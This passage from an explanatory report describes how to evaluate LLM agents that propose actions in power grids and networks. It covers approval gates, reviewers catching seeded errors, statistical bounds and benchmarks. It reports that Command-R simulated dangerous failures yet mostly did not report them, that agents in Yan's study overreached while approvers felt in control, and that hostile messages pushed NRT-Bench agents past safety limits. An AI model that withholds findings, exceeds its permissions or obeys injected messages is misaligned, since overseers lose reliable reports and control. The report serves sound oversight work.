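Keeping seeded errors rare makes the method slow. If there is one seeded error per 100 plans, a team that reviews 20 plans a day needs 200 days to see 40 errors. The team can get results sooner in a simulator, then use the slower control-room test to check whether those results hold on ordinary shifts.

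### Running beside live operations

In the last stage, the agent reads live data and proposes plans, the gate checks them, and engineers approve or reject them. The software discards every command, and other staff run the network as usual. This setup exposes the system to late readings, interruptions and real request volumes, which are hard to reproduce in a simulator. Krentsel and colleagues tested CrossCheck in a similar way.

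Engineers can score each plan afterwards by recalculating its effects with the actual loads. The score is an estimate, because the plan never ran and colleagues may have changed the network in the meantime. If the agent proposed one route and the engineer on duty chose another, the disagreement alone doesn't show which was better.

A live trial is also too slow to measure how often reviewers miss real faults. In the illustrative example, one proposed plan in 100 is unsafe and passes the gate. At 20 plans a day, the reviewer would see one such plan every five days, and collecting 300 would take more than four years. The live trial therefore still needs seeded errors.

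The trial should measure the workload of everyone the agent affects. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) describes a simulation of automatic train operation in the Netherlands. The workload of traffic and network controllers rose because the information from the automatic system did not fit their existing software and procedures. Even if a network agent saves time for the engineer who approves its plans, it could likewise create extra work for the colleague who keeps the maintenance records.

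Reviewers may take less care when they know the agent's actions won't run. The operator should therefore repeat the measurements once the agent controls a few reversible actions, before widening its permissions.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a gate makes no mistake in *n* independent trials. If its true reliability is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is *p*ⁿ. The 95 percent lower bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

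*p*ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

With a reliability below this bound, a clean record would occur less than 5 percent of the time.

| Trials without a failure | 95% lower bound on reliability | Failures per 1,000 actions that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90.5% | 95 |
| 300 | 99.0% | 10 |
| 1,416 | 99.79% | 2 |

Thirty trials without a failure can't rule out a gate that fails almost one time in ten. Raising the lower bound on the gate's success rate to 99.99 percent takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. With 300 trials, a single failure reduces the lower bound from 99.0 to about 98.4 percent.

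The last row uses the number of runs in the comparison of four models on the Greek grid system. Mylonas and colleagues caution that repeated runs of related tasks are not independent samples of live operation. Only 180 of the runs are relevant to the approval rule, because the others contained nothing to approve. The bound for those 180 runs is 98.35 percent, but they came from 15 tasks, which four models each did three times. Counting each task once would lower the bound to 82 percent.

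That last figure is too pessimistic for the gate, which is ordinary software and should treat the same input the same way every time. Engineers can also read its code and try to bypass it, which gives them evidence that repeated runs can't, but they can't inspect a reviewer's attention this way. They also learn little about other reviewers from three hundred decisions by one engineer, so a test of reviewers needs enough people as well as enough plans.

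### What existing evaluations leave out

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that surveys have found no settled way to evaluate AI agents in power systems. Al-Refai and colleagues found the same gap in communication networks and two other engineering fields, along with inadequate human oversight. The available tests cover only some of the procedure, mostly the parts that don't involve people.

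The three researchers behind the Greek system and three others built *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that comes close to the first three stages. It tests whether an agent can find the most dangerous double failures in a model grid with 39 connection points and 46 lines. There are 1,035 ways to lose two lines at once. The agent may simulate only 80 of them and must report 20. A hidden evaluator simulates all 1,035 and checks the report.

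The main score is the share of the 20 worst failures that the agent both simulated and reported. These are averages over eight versions of the grid:

| Method | Worst failures reported with evidence |
|---|---|
| Script that picks the most heavily loaded lines | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Random choice | 8% |
| Command-R 35B | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 1% |

Stronger models have appeared since, but the comparison with a simple script is still worth copying, because a supplier may compare its agent only with other agents. Command-R simulated 13 percent of the worst failures but submitted a report for only one of the eight grids. A reviewer who sees only the final report can't tell whether an agent found no danger or found it and didn't report it.

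The benchmark also defines a false-safe rate, the share of dangerous failures missing from the evidence-backed report. In the pilot, 52 failures count as dangerous, but a report may contain only 20. Even a perfect agent would therefore miss 32, a rate of 62 percent. The results tables don't include this rate. Anyone who adopts it should first make the report long enough to include every dangerous failure.

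PowerAgentBench has a mode in which a person approves selected actions, but the pilot did not use it and also left out voltage limits. Xia adds that the benchmark never gives the agent false data. *PowerBench* (2026), a separate benchmark, found that many failures happened after the agent had already retrieved the evidence it needed, so a reviewer can't assume the agent is right because it lists the right sources.

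NRT-Bench adds hostile messages to a control room run by five LLM agents. With every model tested, attackers sometimes pushed the simulated plant past a safety limit. Extra defences helped some models but made others worse. High-impact actions need approval from what Lee and colleagues call a human console, which is actually a program that follows fixed rules. The benchmark can therefore test whether agents request approval, but not whether a person would notice that a request is dangerous.

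The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) introduces Stormbreaker, a testbed for agents that work with power systems and other operational technology. It supports two kinds of experiment. In configuration transfer, testers change one component, such as the prompt, a tool or the environment, and measure the effect. In limit discovery, they make a scenario harder until the model fails. The announcement gives no results and mentions no human reviewer.

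Utilities could apply both methods to their reviewers. They could keep the plans the same and change only the approval screen, or increase the number of requests per hour until engineers begin to miss seeded errors. The second experiment would measure the fatigue curve, which Turan had to assume.

AI4REALNET, a European project on power grids, railways and air traffic control, focuses much more on people. Its evaluation plan has 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, with methods for measuring operators' workload, trust and experience, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*. The project also uses software to simulate failures and cyberattacks. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* divides the work into two validation campaigns.

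The project mainly uses agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from simulated rewards, so its results may not carry over to LLM agents. The CORDIS report, which covers the project to September 2025, contains no results from trials with operators, and none seem to have appeared since. Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*, announced that the project would combine its components at RTE, the French grid operator, in April 2026. The project runs until March 2027.

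Its measures of trust can't replace a catch rate, since participants in Yan's study felt in control while approving much of the overreach. Some tools need different measures. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* describes GridOptions, which gives operators evidence for and against several options instead of one recommendation. Picking the second option doesn't override anything, so the test should count how often operators choose a safe one.

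German train dispatchers already accept or reject AI recommendations in live operation, according to Railway Gazette International's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers*. Hard-wired protection in the signalling centres prevents dispatchers from authorising unsafe train movements. A good safety record there would be weak evidence that dispatchers can catch bad recommendations, because the protection would block the dangerous ones even if a dispatcher accepted them.

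*How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (Nakamura and Eguchi, 2026) reports the largest study with network engineers, which took place at ShowNet, a temporary network of about 700 devices at a trade fair in Japan. The researchers gave 105 engineers a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 for two weeks in 2025. The chatbot could search design documents, read work tickets and run commands on routers and switches, but the researchers had disabled configuration changes. About 85 percent of its commands ran without syntax errors.

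The engineers rated 389 of the 4,007 answers, less than 10 percent, and gave 265 of those (68.1 percent) a positive rating. The share of all answers that were helpful could be anywhere from 7 percent, if every unrated answer was unhelpful, to 97 percent, if every one was helpful. Neither extreme is likely, but the ratings alone aren't enough to determine the true share.

Nakamura and Eguchi wanted to measure usefulness, and a rating is a reasonable way to do that. But it doesn't show whether engineers catch errors, because an engineer who believes a wrong answer may rate it as helpful. The researchers consider the 68.1 percent consistent with scores of around 70 percent on coding and tool-use benchmarks, but those benchmarks check each answer against a known result instead of relying on users' ratings.

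A follow-up could have the same kind of staff work on an isolated copy of the network, with some wrong answers planted in advance. This would resemble the SpecLens study, in which participants judged edits whose effects were known.

### What to ask a supplier

| What the supplier claims | The test result it would need |
|---|---|
| "Our gate has never released an unsafe action" | The number of different unsafe actions it faced, scored with data the gate didn't use, and the lower bound that follows; its false-rejection rate on safe actions |
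| "A person approves every change" | The share of seeded errors that the operator's own engineers catch on normal shifts, and the share of sound plans they reject |
| "Engineers approve 97 percent of the agent's plans" | The same catch rate, plus an independent check of a random sample of approved plans |
| "Two layers of protection make a mistake almost impossible" | The unsafe-approval rate with the gate and the reviewer working together, not the product of their separate rates |
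| "The system is 99.8 percent reliable" | About 1,500 independent trials without a failure, each of which gave the system a real chance to fail |
| "Our agent leads the benchmark" | Its score on a copy of the operator's own network, next to that of a simple script, with a list of the dangers it missed |
| "Engineers find it helpful" | Ratings for a random sample of answers, and the share of planted wrong answers that engineers notice |
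| "It saves the control room time" | The time to reach a correct decision, including phone calls and corrections, and the workload of the other staff involved |
| "Operators can stop it at any moment" | Repeated stop tests in the middle of a plan, with the number of commands that ran after the engineer pressed stop and the state of the network afterwards |
| "It is ready for live control" | Several weeks beside live operations with seeded errors, and results that meet limits the operator set beforehand |
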